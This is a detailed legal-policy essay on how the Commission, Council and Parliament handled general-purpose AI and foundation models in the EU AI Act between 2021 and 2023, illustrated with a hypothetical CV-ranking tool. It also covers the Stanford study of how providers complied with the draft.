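# General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2023: the positions of the Commission, the Council and the Parliament

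## The Commission's 2021 proposal and why general-purpose systems largely fell outside it

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's law on developing, selling and using AI. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023. In between, they argued at length over general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks and that other companies build into their own products. The usual example is a large language model, which its developer trains on huge quantities of text and customers use to answer emails, draft contracts or sort job applications. OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the strongest such models of its day, had already come out in June 2020. The Commission nevertheless tied most of the proposal's duties to the specific use for which a company sells a system,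 and a company can sell a language model without naming a specific use.

Three institutions make EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole right to propose it. The Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, then each work out their own amendments. The European Parliament's briefing on the proposal, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes the Parliament and the Council as being on an equal footing, so neither can pass a law that the other rejects. They settle their differences largely in trilogues, which are closed negotiations that also include the Commission. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) calls these "informal back-room compromise".

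### A product-safety law for AI

The Commission modelled its proposal on the EU's rules for physical products. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the wording to a 2008 decision that serves as a template for product-safety legislation, and market surveillance authorities, which already police other goods, would enforce the Act. Under product-safety law, a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it, and those requirements depend on what the product is for. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer must meet the European standard EN 15382 to sell such a fabric for roads, and EN 13361 to sell it for dams.

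The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. The highest level was a short list of banned practices, including social scoring by public authorities and certain kinds of manipulation. The next level was high-risk systems, which companies could sell only after meeting all the Act's requirements. Some of these were safety components of products that EU law already covered. The rest were uses listed in Annex III across eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, companies had to tell people that they were dealing with a machine. All other systems counted as minimal risk, and the Commission only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for them.

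### From a stated purpose to a list of duties

Suppose a software firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The firm pays a model company for access to a language model rather than training its own. It writes instructions for the model to compare each CV with a job description, adds an interface and sells the result to employers under its own name. Under the Act, a "provider" is a business that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The software firm is therefore a provider, specifically a downstream provider because it builds on someone else's model. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority (the 2021 text uses "user" for this role).

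Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends it, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The definition does not cover other ways people could use the software, so a provider can influence its own obligations to some extent by how it describes the system. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an article on the law as adopted, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reports that some providers of general-purpose systems are forbidding high-risk uses in their licence terms.

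The next step is to compare the stated purpose with Annex III. Its employment entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, for instance by screening or filtering applications. Ranking CVs clearly falls within it, so the tool is high-risk. If the firm had used the same model and nearly the same code to rank restaurant reviews, its product would have been in the lowest risk tier.

The heavy duties apply only at this point. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk-management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks, remove or reduce them as far as possible through design, and test the product against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 10 requires data whose statistical properties suit the people the tool will assess. Further articles require technical documentation, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy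 and security. Before it is sold, the product must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets all of these requirements. For recruitment software, the provider carries out the check itself and signs a declaration.

The stated purpose also determines how demanding these duties are. Testing only has to go as far as the intended purpose requires, and the appropriate level of accuracy depends on that purpose too. Boine and Rolnick suggest that a system for employment or immigration may have to be more accurate than an app that recognises songs.

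Article 9 of the Commission's proposal did require providers to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of proper use. Article 3 defines such misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose and that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This works well enough for the CV tool. The software firm should expect that some employers will reject everyone below the top ten without reading their applications, or will use the tool to decide which existing staff to dismiss. But when a developer offers a language model for no particular use, it is hard to say what would count as a departure. A second difficulty seems more serious, which is that Article 9 applies only to systems that are already high-risk. Even if a model company expected customers to rank CVs with its model, this expectation would not by itself bring the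 model under Article 9.

### What the proposal provided for general-purpose systems

Nothing in the proposal exempted general-purpose systems, and no article dealt with them. A language model probably met the definition of an AI system, which covered software that uses machine learning to generate content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. It could be high-risk if its developer advertised it for sorting job applications. It was less clear whether a model was high-risk if its developer offered it for any task involving text. "Any task" arguably includes recruitment, but the definition of intended purpose referred to a "specific context", which suggests that such a general offer was not enough. In November 2021, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) expressly adopted the second reading.

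The drafters knew that companies build on one another's models. The technical documentation for a high-risk system had to describe any pre-trained systems from third parties and how the provider had used or modified them. Under Recital 60, suppliers of pre-trained models, data and software tools were expected to cooperate "as appropriate" with providers and deployers. A recital explains a law and helps courts interpret it, but it creates no duty. No article gave a provider the right to information from the company that supplied its model.

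Under Article 28(1)(b), anyone who modified the intended purpose of a high-risk system already on the market became its provider and took over the provider's duties. A firm that bought an exam-marking system and resold it for recruitment would fall under this rule, since exam marking is itself a high-risk use. The rule did not cover a business that gave a high-risk purpose to a system that was not already high-risk, which is how general-purpose systems usually come to have high-risk uses.

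Two sets of rules applied whether or not Annex III listed a system. The first was the list of prohibited practices, which covered sale as well as use. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that the ban on manipulative systems would be effective, because a vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation. The recitals tied that ban to systems "intended" to distort behaviour, and few vendors would admit to such an intention. The second set required transparency. Providers had to design chatbots so that people knew they were talking to a machine, unless this was obvious, and deployers had to disclose images, audio or video that AI had generated or altered and that a viewer might take for authentic. These rules would have required a model company with a public chatbot to make sure users knew it was a machine, but not to examine the model's training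 data or test the model for bias.

### The Commission's reasons for regulating uses

The Commission's case for regulating uses of AI started from the technology's versatility. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) called AI "an emerging general-purpose technology", a family of programming techniques that people can use for desirable or harmful ends. If the same technique filters spam and decides who gets a job interview, a rule about the technique will be too strict for the first use or too lax for the second.

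The Commission considered several designs for the law. They ranged from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI regardless of risk, and one left each sector to its own rules. The Commission chose mandatory requirements for high-risk uses and voluntary codes for the rest. In the explanatory memorandum to the proposal, it defended this choice as the minimum necessary to deal with the risks without unduly hindering technological development. It estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. If the requirements had applied to all AI, the maker of a spam filter would have faced the same kind of costs for little gain in safety. The Commission also explained in the memorandum that a system's risk class depended on its specific purpose and manner of use as well as its function, as in existing product-safety law.

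Gabriele Mazzini, whom *Artificial intelligence in Europe* (Samila, 2024) introduces as the Act's chief architect, led the drafting inside the Commission. He later described the central question as how to regulate something so "transformative, versatile, and fast-evolving" without stifling innovation, and presented the Act as a response to concern about trust in technology. Regulating AI according to its uses is one reasonable way to pursue these aims, because it identifies the point at which harm reaches people. But the business at that point may not have the means to prevent the harm if its tool is built on someone else's model.

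### The criticism of "intended purpose"

Claire Boine, a legal scholar, and David Rolnick, a computer scientist, centre their critique on that difficulty. They argue that the requirements for high-risk systems assume a provider knows a system's purpose before building it. A provider can remove risks "through adequate design" only if it knows during design what the system is for. The developer of a general-purpose system does not know whether anyone will use it in a high-risk setting. It also could not comply in advance as a precaution, because the right data and level of accuracy depend on the setting and the people there. A geotextile manufacturer can work to one standard for roads and another for dams, but a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to count, and building it separately for each would defeat the point of a general model.

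Boine and Rolnick also expect deployers to struggle to comply. A school or local authority that wanted to use a general-purpose system for a high-risk task would need access to the training data, enough information to write the technical documentation and, in most cases, the expertise to fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). They expect that many would ignore the law and others would avoid such systems altogether.

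They also object to the premise that risk follows from context. Lawyers have filed briefs citing court decisions that GPT-4 had invented, although drafting a brief was not on the Commission's list. Researchers repurposed an open drug-discovery model and obtained 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Cleaner or more representative data would not have reduced that danger, which came from what the model could do. Boine and Rolnick trace the Commission's approach to its White Paper of February 2020, which had already tied high risk to sector and intended use. Public debate at the time was about narrow statistical tools such as COMPAS, which American courts used to predict reoffending. The Commission kept the scheme after GPT-3 appeared.

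The argument about the order of events is a strong objection to the duties as the Commission wrote them, but weaker support for the claim that a model company can do nothing useful ahead of time. Before anyone plans to use its model for recruitment, the company can record where its training data came from, test for common biases and secure the model against attack. The 2021 text did not separate this work from tests that only make sense for a known use.

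### Who owes what for the CV-ranking tool

Under the 2021 text, the software firm has almost all the obligations. It must manage the risks, take responsibility for the data, write the documentation, assess conformity and monitor the tool after the sale. The employer must follow the firm's instructions, monitor the tool in operation and keep the logs under its control. The model company has no obligations under the high-risk rules, so long as its own documents do not present recruitment as a use for the model. Recital 60 is the only passage that calls for its cooperation, so anything else the software firm needs from it will depend on their contract.

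The duty on data is the most awkward for the software firm because Article 10, on its face, makes the firm answerable for the quality of the language model's original training data, which it cannot inspect. Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool that, according to Boine and Rolnick, filtered out CVs containing the word "woman". A language model may have learned a similar bias from its training text. The firm can test for this by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing their ranks. If it finds a bias, it can rewrite its instructions, fine-tune the model where the model company allows this, or change supplier. Mazzini, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, concedes that smaller HR-technology firms may struggle with the Act's requirements, especially while technical standards are missing, and thinks a more sector-specific approach could have eased the problem.

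The outcome changes if the employer does not use a software firm and a recruiter instead pastes fifty CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. Boine and Rolnick hold that a deployer would violate the Act simply by using a general-purpose system in a high-risk context, but the wording supports this reading less than they suggest. The model company never intended the chatbot for recruitment, so the chatbot is not a high-risk system, and Article 28(1)(b) does not apply to an employer who gives a new purpose to a system that is not high-risk. An authority might argue that the employer had developed a recruitment system for its own use and so become its provider, though typing a request into a chatbot involves little development. If that argument failed, nobody would be responsible for meeting the high-risk duties for the ranking.

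## The Council's move from exemption to conditional duties, 2021 to 2022

The Council's presidency rotates every six months, and the government holding it drafts the compromise texts that the other governments discuss. Slovenia held the presidency in the second half of 2021 and drafted an exemption for general-purpose AI. France, which held it in the first half of 2022, replaced the exemption with duties. Czechia followed in the second half of 2022 and kept the duties, but delayed most of them until the Commission had worked out how they should apply.

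### The Slovenian exemption

Slovenia circulated its draft on 29 November 2021, after 18 member states had sent written comments on the early articles. Its new Recital 70a stated that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". A new Article 52a therefore provided that selling or using such a system would not in itself bring it under the Act, whether or not the developer released it as open-source software. In the summary at the front of the draft, the Council wrote that doing either should not "trigger any of the requirements".

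Responsibility passed to whoever gave the system a regulated purpose. Under Article 52a(2), anyone who sold a general-purpose system under their own name for such a purpose, or used it for one, counted as its provider. Article 52a(3) extended the rule to anyone who built the system into a regulated product, whether or not they modified it. The software firm with the CV-ranking tool would have been a provider, as it already was under the Commission's text. The rule also covered an employer whose recruiter pasted CVs into a general chatbot, a case for which the Commission's text arguably made nobody responsible. That employer would have had to meet the high-risk requirements for software it had not built and could not inspect. Recital 70a called on the developer to cooperate "as appropriate" but did not oblige it to.

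The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argued against the exemption while France was reviewing governments' comments on Article 52a. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, pointed out that one language model could underlie several hundred products, so a single flaw could spread to all of them. It cited research that had found an anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. Under Article 52a, each company that built on such a model would have had to find and correct the bias itself. Many of those companies would be small European firms, while the models' developers were almost all large American or Chinese ones. The institute concluded that developers were "best placed to estimate foreseeable uses and misuses".

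Some of the institute's evidence supports the opposing view. It noted that GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs, and a developer surprised by its own model's abilities will also struggle to predict how customers will use it. The institute conceded that nobody could foresee every use, so its alternative would have required developers to meet the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, but the other high-risk requirements only "to the fullest extent possible". Developers would also have had to assess foreseeable misuse, repeat the assessment as new uses emerged, and undergo a check by an outside body.

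### The French and Czech drafts

France's draft of 13 May 2022 (Council of the EU, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil*, 2022) replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. Under the draft, a general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, itself had to meet the high-risk requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions for use, and accuracy and security. France left out automatic logging and human oversight, presumably because both depend so much on the finished product. Article 55a(3) exempted all micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from these duties. That category includes firms with up to 249 employees, within certain financial limits, so the developer of a widely used model could have had no duties under Article 4b.

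France gave its reasons three days later in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022). It wanted a better balance between the developers of general-purpose systems and the companies that build high-risk products on them, with a "fair distribution of responsibilities" and a level playing field along the supply chain. France did not name the governments that had pressed for the change. It also explained that it had limited risk management to risks against which a provider could take "reasonable and realistic measures", which suggests that the governments worried about overloading providers even as they extended the duties to more of them.

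Czechia changed Article 4b in September with the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022). The article now referred to the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, including logging and human oversight, but none of them would apply until the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act. An implementing act is a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law, subject to a vote of member-state representatives. Czechia also tightened the exemption for smaller firms, because a large company could have avoided the duties by working through a small partner or subsidiary.

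The member states' representatives in Brussels approved the final text unanimously on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it on 6 December as the general approach, the Council's position for negotiations with the Parliament. The rules on general-purpose systems were almost unchanged since September, but the final text postponed the provider's administrative duties, such as registration, until the implementing acts applied. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* describes the rules as unchanged. The representatives agreed the wording 12 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, so they were not reacting to it. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, nevertheless dates the Council's proposal to "just after the launch of ChatGPT".

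### How Articles 4a and 4b worked

The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, such as recognising speech, answering questions or translating. The system may be used in many contexts and built into many other systems. The definition sets no threshold of size or capability, so a simple speech recogniser could qualify as well as GPT-3.

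Article 4a took general-purpose AI systems out of the ordinary scheme for high-risk AI. The bans on certain practices, the transparency rules, and the provisions on supervised testing and voluntary codes still applied, but otherwise providers had to comply only with Article 4b. This held even if the provider sold an unfinished model for the customer to fine-tune.

Article 4b(1) placed duties on providers of general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them. The test depended on what customers could do with a system rather than on what its provider advertised, so almost every large language model would have met it. The Commission had 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adopt implementing acts that would "specify and adapt" the high-risk requirements, taking into account the systems' characteristics, technical feasibility, the supply chain and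 market developments. The duties began only when those acts applied, so if the Commission had missed its deadline, the duties would have been delayed too.

Most high-risk requirements refer to a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose system lacks. Under Article 4b(6), providers therefore had to read each mention of the intended purpose as the possible use of their system in high-risk settings. Article 9, for example, required a provider to identify the foreseeable risks "most likely to occur" in view of the intended purpose. A model company would have had to do this for recruitment, exam marking, policing, migration and every other listed high-risk use its model could plausibly serve. Boine and Rolnick's objection that the right data and level of accuracy depend on the setting applies fully to this rule. The Council left the Commission to solve the problem in the implementing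 acts.

The administrative duties in Article 4b(2) were lighter than those of an ordinary high-risk provider. The model company had to assess its system's conformity, sign a declaration, affix the CE mark, register the system, monitor it after sale and correct any failings. It did not need a formal quality management system, and the list omitted the duty to report serious incidents. The company could assess conformity itself, by checking its documentation against the requirements and its development process against the documentation. The Future of Life Institute had wanted an outside body to do the assessment.

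Article 4b(5) may have mattered most to downstream companies. It required the provider of a general-purpose system to cooperate with other providers who wanted to use the system in a high-risk product, and to give them the information they needed to comply. Unlike the requirements in Article 4b(1), this duty did not expressly depend on an implementing act, although the Commission could adopt one to specify what providers had to share. The provider could still protect its trade secrets, which would probably have caused disputes about training data.

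In its covering note to the general approach, the Council presented the implementing act as a way to adapt the rules to the technology and ensure that member states "keep the final say". The Parliament has no vote on implementing acts, so governments would have controlled the part of the law that mattered most to model companies.

### The exception in Article 4c

Under Article 4c(1), a provider was exempt from all of Article 4b if it explicitly excluded high-risk uses in the instructions or other information that came with the system. Czechia changed France's wording from "any" high-risk uses to "all". A company might have read "any" as permission to rule out one use and claim the exemption.

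Two conditions in Article 4c(2) were meant to stop providers from treating the exclusion as a formality. The provider had to make it in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The Council did not define "misuse" as a separate term, but here it must at least include use for a purpose the provider had excluded.

Under these conditions, a model company must judge whether its customers are likely to ignore the prohibition before it can know whether its exclusion is valid. It cannot simply say that it has no idea how people will use a general model, because good faith presumably rules out deliberate ignorance. This task is still easier than the one in Article 4b(6), because the company does not have to foresee each high-risk use and its particular risks. An enquiry from a recruitment firm, or a competitor's experience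 with a similar model, might be enough evidence for it to judge.

The scope of the exception would have depended on the meaning of "sufficient reasons" and "may be misused". Read literally, these words would have denied the exception to almost every popular language model, since any provider with thousands of customers has reason to think that one of them may break the terms. If providers lost the exception only when they had specific evidence about their own customers, most could have relied on a paragraph in their terms of use. The Council did not say which reading it meant. An authority would probably have looked for evidence between these extremes, such as a pattern of sales to employers or advertising that hinted at use in recruitment.

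Under Article 4c(3), a provider that detected misuse after the sale, or heard of it from others, had to take "all necessary and proportionate measures" to prevent more of it, considering its scale and the seriousness of the risks. In the French draft, only "statistically significant trends" of misuse had triggered this duty, and a provider could hardly have identified such trends without comprehensive data on its customers. The Czech wording was stricter, since one credible report could be enough, but it contained no duty to look for misuse. The duty to monitor a system after sale came from Article 4b(2), which did not apply to a provider with a valid exclusion. A provider that paid little attention to its customers would therefore have found less misuse that it had to act on.

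The Council also did not specify whether a provider could lose the exception later. A provider might make an exclusion honestly at the time of sale, but dozens of reports of misuse over the next year could make it look implausible. The more natural reading is that those reports would amount to "sufficient reasons" and make Article 4b apply again, but a provider could have argued that the test applied only when it made the exclusion.

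### The CV-ranking tool under the general approach

The software firm's tool would still normally have been high-risk. The Council added an exception, in Article 6(3), for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to create a significant risk. The firm might have been able to use this exception if employers read every application and used the ranking only to put them in order, but it would have had little chance if they interviewed only the top ten applicants.

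If the model company permits recruitment uses, its model can become a component of a high-risk system, so Article 4b applies. Once the implementing acts are in force, the company must consider recruitment among the possible uses when it assesses risks and examines its data for bias. It must also give the software firm the information the firm needs. This would help the firm, which cannot inspect the training data itself. The firm would still be the provider of the finished tool, with all of a provider's high-risk duties.

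If the model company instead forbids all high-risk uses and the software firm signs up without describing its product, the exclusion probably holds. The firm then breaches its contract by selling the tool, and has no right to information under Article 4b(5). When the model company learns of the tool, perhaps from a rejected applicant's complaint, it must act, and closing the firm's account would be the obvious measure. If the company's sales staff had helped the firm write its instructions for ranking CVs, however, the company could hardly claim good faith, and Article 4b would apply despite its terms. A developer that had published its model for anyone to download would have no account to close, and it is unclear what Article 4c(3) could have required of it beyond a warning.

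In the example of the recruiter using a general chatbot, the chatbot's provider would now have had duties under Article 4b because the chatbot "may be used" to rank applicants. The provider could have avoided those duties by validly excluding that use. The text no longer contained Article 52a's rule for people who merely used a general-purpose system. Whether the recruiter took on a provider's responsibilities would have depended on a new Article 23a, which set out when other businesses did so.

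### Objections to the general approach

On 30 November 2022, a week before ministers adopted the text, the European employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) argued that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach", and noted that the Commission had not included such systems. The objection has some merit. Under Article 4b, a company whose customers used its model only to rank restaurant reviews would have had the same duties as one whose customers ranked job applicants, unless it excluded high-risk uses. But the Commission's text had left the company supplying the model without high-risk duties, and BusinessEurope itself asked for a "fair and proportionate allocation of responsibilities" along the supply chain, without proposing how to achieve it.

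BusinessEurope's prediction about the market seems stronger. It warned that Europe would be "cut off" from products that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas. Article 4c gave providers a reason to forbid such uses, because a few lines in their terms would exempt them from all of Article 4b. A software firm building a high-risk product would then have to find a provider willing to accept the duties, train its own model or leave the market. Luca Bertuzzi has reported that, under the law as adopted, some providers now forbid high-risk uses, which suggests that the concern was reasonable.

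BusinessEurope also called for a full impact assessment in consultation with everyone affected. The Council promised a consultation and a "detailed impact assessment" in its covering note and again in its press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). But neither Article 4b nor the accompanying Recital 12c mentions an impact assessment, so the Commission could have adopted the implementing acts without one.

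Corporate Europe Observatory, which usually opposes business lobbies, also criticised this mechanism, saying the Council had left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. The Council could reply that a fixed list of requirements written in 2022 might soon have been out of date. But the general approach specified who would have duties and left their content open, so a company developing models could not have worked out from it how much testing for bias it would have to do.

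## The Parliament's duties for foundation models, June 2023

The Parliament settled its position six months after the Council, and by then ChatGPT had changed the debate. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the work as rapporteurs, drafting the amendments and preparing to negotiate them with the Council. Tudorache told the Associated Press that any remaining doubts about regulating general-purpose AI vanished quickly once ChatGPT "exploded" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Europe's first AI rules*). Members postponed a committee vote planned for 26 April 2023 so they could reconsider the text (Agence Europe, *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*). The two lead committees approved it on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act* press release). The full Parliament followed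 on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (SCL, *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, 2023).

The Parliament wrote providers' duties into the law itself, whereas the Council had decided that providers would have duties but left the Commission to define them. In Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023), Tudorache said the Council had thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT, which is a little unfair given that decision.

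### Models and the systems built on them

The European Parliament placed duties on the foundation model inside a general-purpose AI system, whereas the Council's rules applied to the system itself. Article 3(1c) of the Parliament's text defines a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Article 3(1d) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that people can use in many applications for which it was not specifically designed. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a foundation model, while ChatGPT, which gives the public an interface to such models, is a general-purpose AI system. The CV-ranking tool also runs on a foundation model but has a specific purpose. By regulating the model, the Parliament could apply the same duties to it regardless of which products companies built from it.

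In Recital 60g, the Parliament excluded pre-trained models with a narrow range of applications from its definition of foundation models, because it considered them easier to interpret and so less unpredictable. The duties would not have applied to a simple speech recogniser, which could have met the Council's definition. The Parliament set no figure for the data or computing power that makes something a foundation model. Article 3(1e) defined "large training runs" as those above a "very high threshold" of computing resources without giving the threshold, and the article on foundation models did not use the term.

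### What Article 28b required

The Parliament set out the new duties in Article 28b. Lawyers at Covington wrote on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy, that these duties were perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's drafts.

Under Article 28b(1), a provider had to meet the article's requirements before putting a foundation model on the market or into service, whether it sold access online, embedded the model in a product or published it under an open-source licence. Article 2(5e) exempted many open-source components, but the exemption expressly excluded foundation models. Article 28b also lacked the Council's exemption for smaller firms, so a start-up that gave its model away would have had the same duties as Google.

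Paragraph 2 listed seven duties, beginning with risk reduction in point (a). Under point (b), providers could use only datasets subject to appropriate governance, which meant checking whether the sources were suitable, looking for biases and mitigating them. Point (c) required appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity. To judge these levels, providers had to consider the state of the art, as reflected in technical standards and benchmarks, whereas the Council had considered possible high-risk uses. Providers had to maintain the levels throughout the model's life, which is harder for open-source developers because they cannot update copies that others have downloaded.

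The remaining duties were more administrative. Providers had to apply standards for reducing energy use and waste, once those standards existed, and make it possible to measure the model's consumption. They had to write documentation and instructions that let downstream providers meet their own obligations, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years. They also had to register the model in an EU database and set up a quality management system, which the Council had not asked of providers of general-purpose AI.

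The Parliament relied on providers' own assessments of their models and did not require approval from an outside body. It explained in Recital 60h that expertise in conformity assessment was lacking and that auditors were still developing their methods. It mentioned using independent experts only as one appropriate method.

Paragraph 4 added duties for providers of generative AI, meaning systems specifically intended to produce content such as complex text, images, audio or video. Providers had to ensure that people knew they were dealing with a machine. They had to train the model with adequate safeguards against illegal content, while respecting freedom of expression. They also had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyright-protected training data. The summary might have been the most laborious duty, since a developer that has collected text from millions of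 web pages will seldom know who holds the rights to each.

Downstream use mattered in paragraph 4, which covered providers whose models were used in generative systems and firms that specialised a model for that purpose. If a developer released a general model and another company later turned it into a chatbot, the paragraph would have applied to both, even though the developer had already finished training the model.

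### Foreseeable risks without a stated use

Paragraph 2(a) matters most for the dispute over foresight. It required the provider to demonstrate, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks" before and throughout development. These included risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. After development, the provider had to document the remaining "non-mitigable risks".

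Paragraph 2(a) required this analysis from every provider of a foundation model. Unlike the Council's Article 4b, it applied whether or not the model might have a high-risk use, and a provider could not avoid it by excluding such uses. Terms of use that banned using the model for recruitment might have counted as one way to reduce risk, but the duty would have remained. The paragraph also covered risks from uses that were not on the high-risk list, such as the threat to health and safety from a chatbot that explains how to make a poison.

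A provider looking for a foundation model's risks to fundamental rights has to imagine how someone might use it, for example to choose employees or tenants, because a model that nobody uses does not discriminate against anyone. The Parliament did not define which risks are reasonably foreseeable, and its definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" was little help because it still depended on an intended purpose. Some risks appear in tests of the model alone, such as a tendency to rank CVs lower when they carry women's names. Others depend on facts the provider never sees, such as an employer's habit of writing job descriptions that count against people who have taken career breaks.

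Article 28b requires providers to document "non-mitigable risks" but does not specify how far they must reduce a risk, or whether a risk they could remove only at great expense counts as non-mitigable. It also does not forbid releasing a model whose documented risks are serious. Because the analysis in paragraph 2(a) is part of development, providers would not have had to repeat it when customers found new uses. The Future of Life Institute had proposed requiring them to do so.

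### The Parliament's reasons

In Recital 60g, the European Parliament justified the duties by the models' complexity and "unexpected impact", and by the downstream provider's lack of control over their development, which creates an imbalance of power. It added that the duties did not amount to treating foundation models as high-risk systems. In Recital 60e, it noted that companies can reuse each model in countless systems, including for tasks its developer did not train it to do. In the plenary debate of 13 June, Tudorache argued that the models had to be safe because millions of smaller companies and hundreds of millions of people might use them (European Parliament, *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga*, 2023).

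Unexpected impact is an awkward reason for a duty limited to foreseeable risks, since a developer will struggle to foresee what it does not expect. The argument that the developer controls the model seems stronger because it holds even if the developer is poor at foreseeing risks. The developer chooses the training data and can retrain the model. The software firm with the CV-ranking tool can do neither, so only the developer can correct a bias in the model at its source.

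In Recital 58a, the Parliament described deployers as "best placed to understand" how a high-risk system will be used in practice. They know the setting and the people affected, so they can identify significant risks that nobody foresaw during development. The Parliament therefore wanted deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, and not to use it if they could not produce a plan to mitigate the risks. The Future of Life Institute had also used the phrase "best placed", but to describe developers. Both descriptions can be right, because an employer knows its applicants and a model company can see flaws that recur across many customers. But Recital 58a concerns high-risk systems, so it offers little help with a chatbot that nobody has classified as high-risk.

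Others still thought that risk depended mainly on use. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that risk depended on where people applied the technology, and contrasted medical and legal uses with accounting and advertising. In the plenary debate, Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, praised the Parliament's work on general-purpose AI but also called the focus on the use of technology the "future-proof" approach.

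### The CV-ranking tool under Articles 28 and 28a

The software firm would have remained the provider of the finished tool, with all the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The Parliament added a condition that a listed use must pose a significant risk of harm to count as high-risk, but software that ranks job applicants would probably have met it.

Before the firm signed up, the model company would already have had to examine its data for bias, test the model and write documentation for downstream providers. Once the firm built the model into its tool, Article 28(2) would have entitled it to the technical documentation, technical access and other assistance it needed to comply. This right covered foundation models "directly integrated" in a high-risk system, and a model company might have argued that a tool that only sends requests to the company's servers does not integrate the model.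 Recital 60f suggests otherwise, since it calls for the company to cooperate for as long as it provides online access, unless it hands over the model with extensive information about its data and development, or restricts the service so that the firm can comply without further help.

The two companies would also have had to specify this assistance in a written agreement. Article 28(2b) protected trade secrets but allowed their disclosure once the parties had taken measures to keep them confidential. The firm might therefore have learned details about the training data that the model company would never publish.

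Article 28a was meant to help small firms, which have little power to negotiate such agreements. It would have made unfair terms non-binding if a supplier had imposed them unilaterally on a start-up or a small or medium-sized firm. For example, a model company could not have reserved the exclusive right to decide whether its documentation met the contract, or shifted fines under the Act onto the firm. The company would have had to prove that it had not imposed the term. However, a term would have counted as imposed only if the customer had tried to negotiate it, and a firm that accepts standard terms online by ticking a box has usually not tried.

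A model company that forbade high-risk uses would still have had to comply with Article 28b, which would have removed much of the Council's incentive to forbid them. The Parliament did not address what would happen if the software firm ignored such a ban. Read literally, Article 28(2) would have required the model company to assist the software firm despite the breach of contract, though the model company could presumably have closed the firm's account.

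The employer would have had to assign trained people to oversee the tool and assess its effect on applicants' rights. The position of a recruiter who pastes fifty CVs into a general chatbot is less certain. Article 28(1)(ba), which filled a gap in the Commission's text, made a deployer the provider if it substantially modified a general-purpose system in a way that made it high-risk. A modification counted as substantial if it changed the purpose for which the system had been assessed. But typing a request does not change the chatbot, so an authority would have had trouble calling it a modification. The provider of the underlying model would at least have had to consider foreseeable risks, and the use of a chatbot to compare CVs is easy to foresee.

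### How ten providers scored against the draft

The day after the plenary vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), which assessed whether companies already met these requirements. They identified 22 requirements for foundation models in the Parliament's text and chose the 12 that they could assess from public information. These covered data (three requirements), computing resources (two), the model itself (four) and its deployment (three). They scored ten providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors scored every provider independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The whole team then settled the differences.

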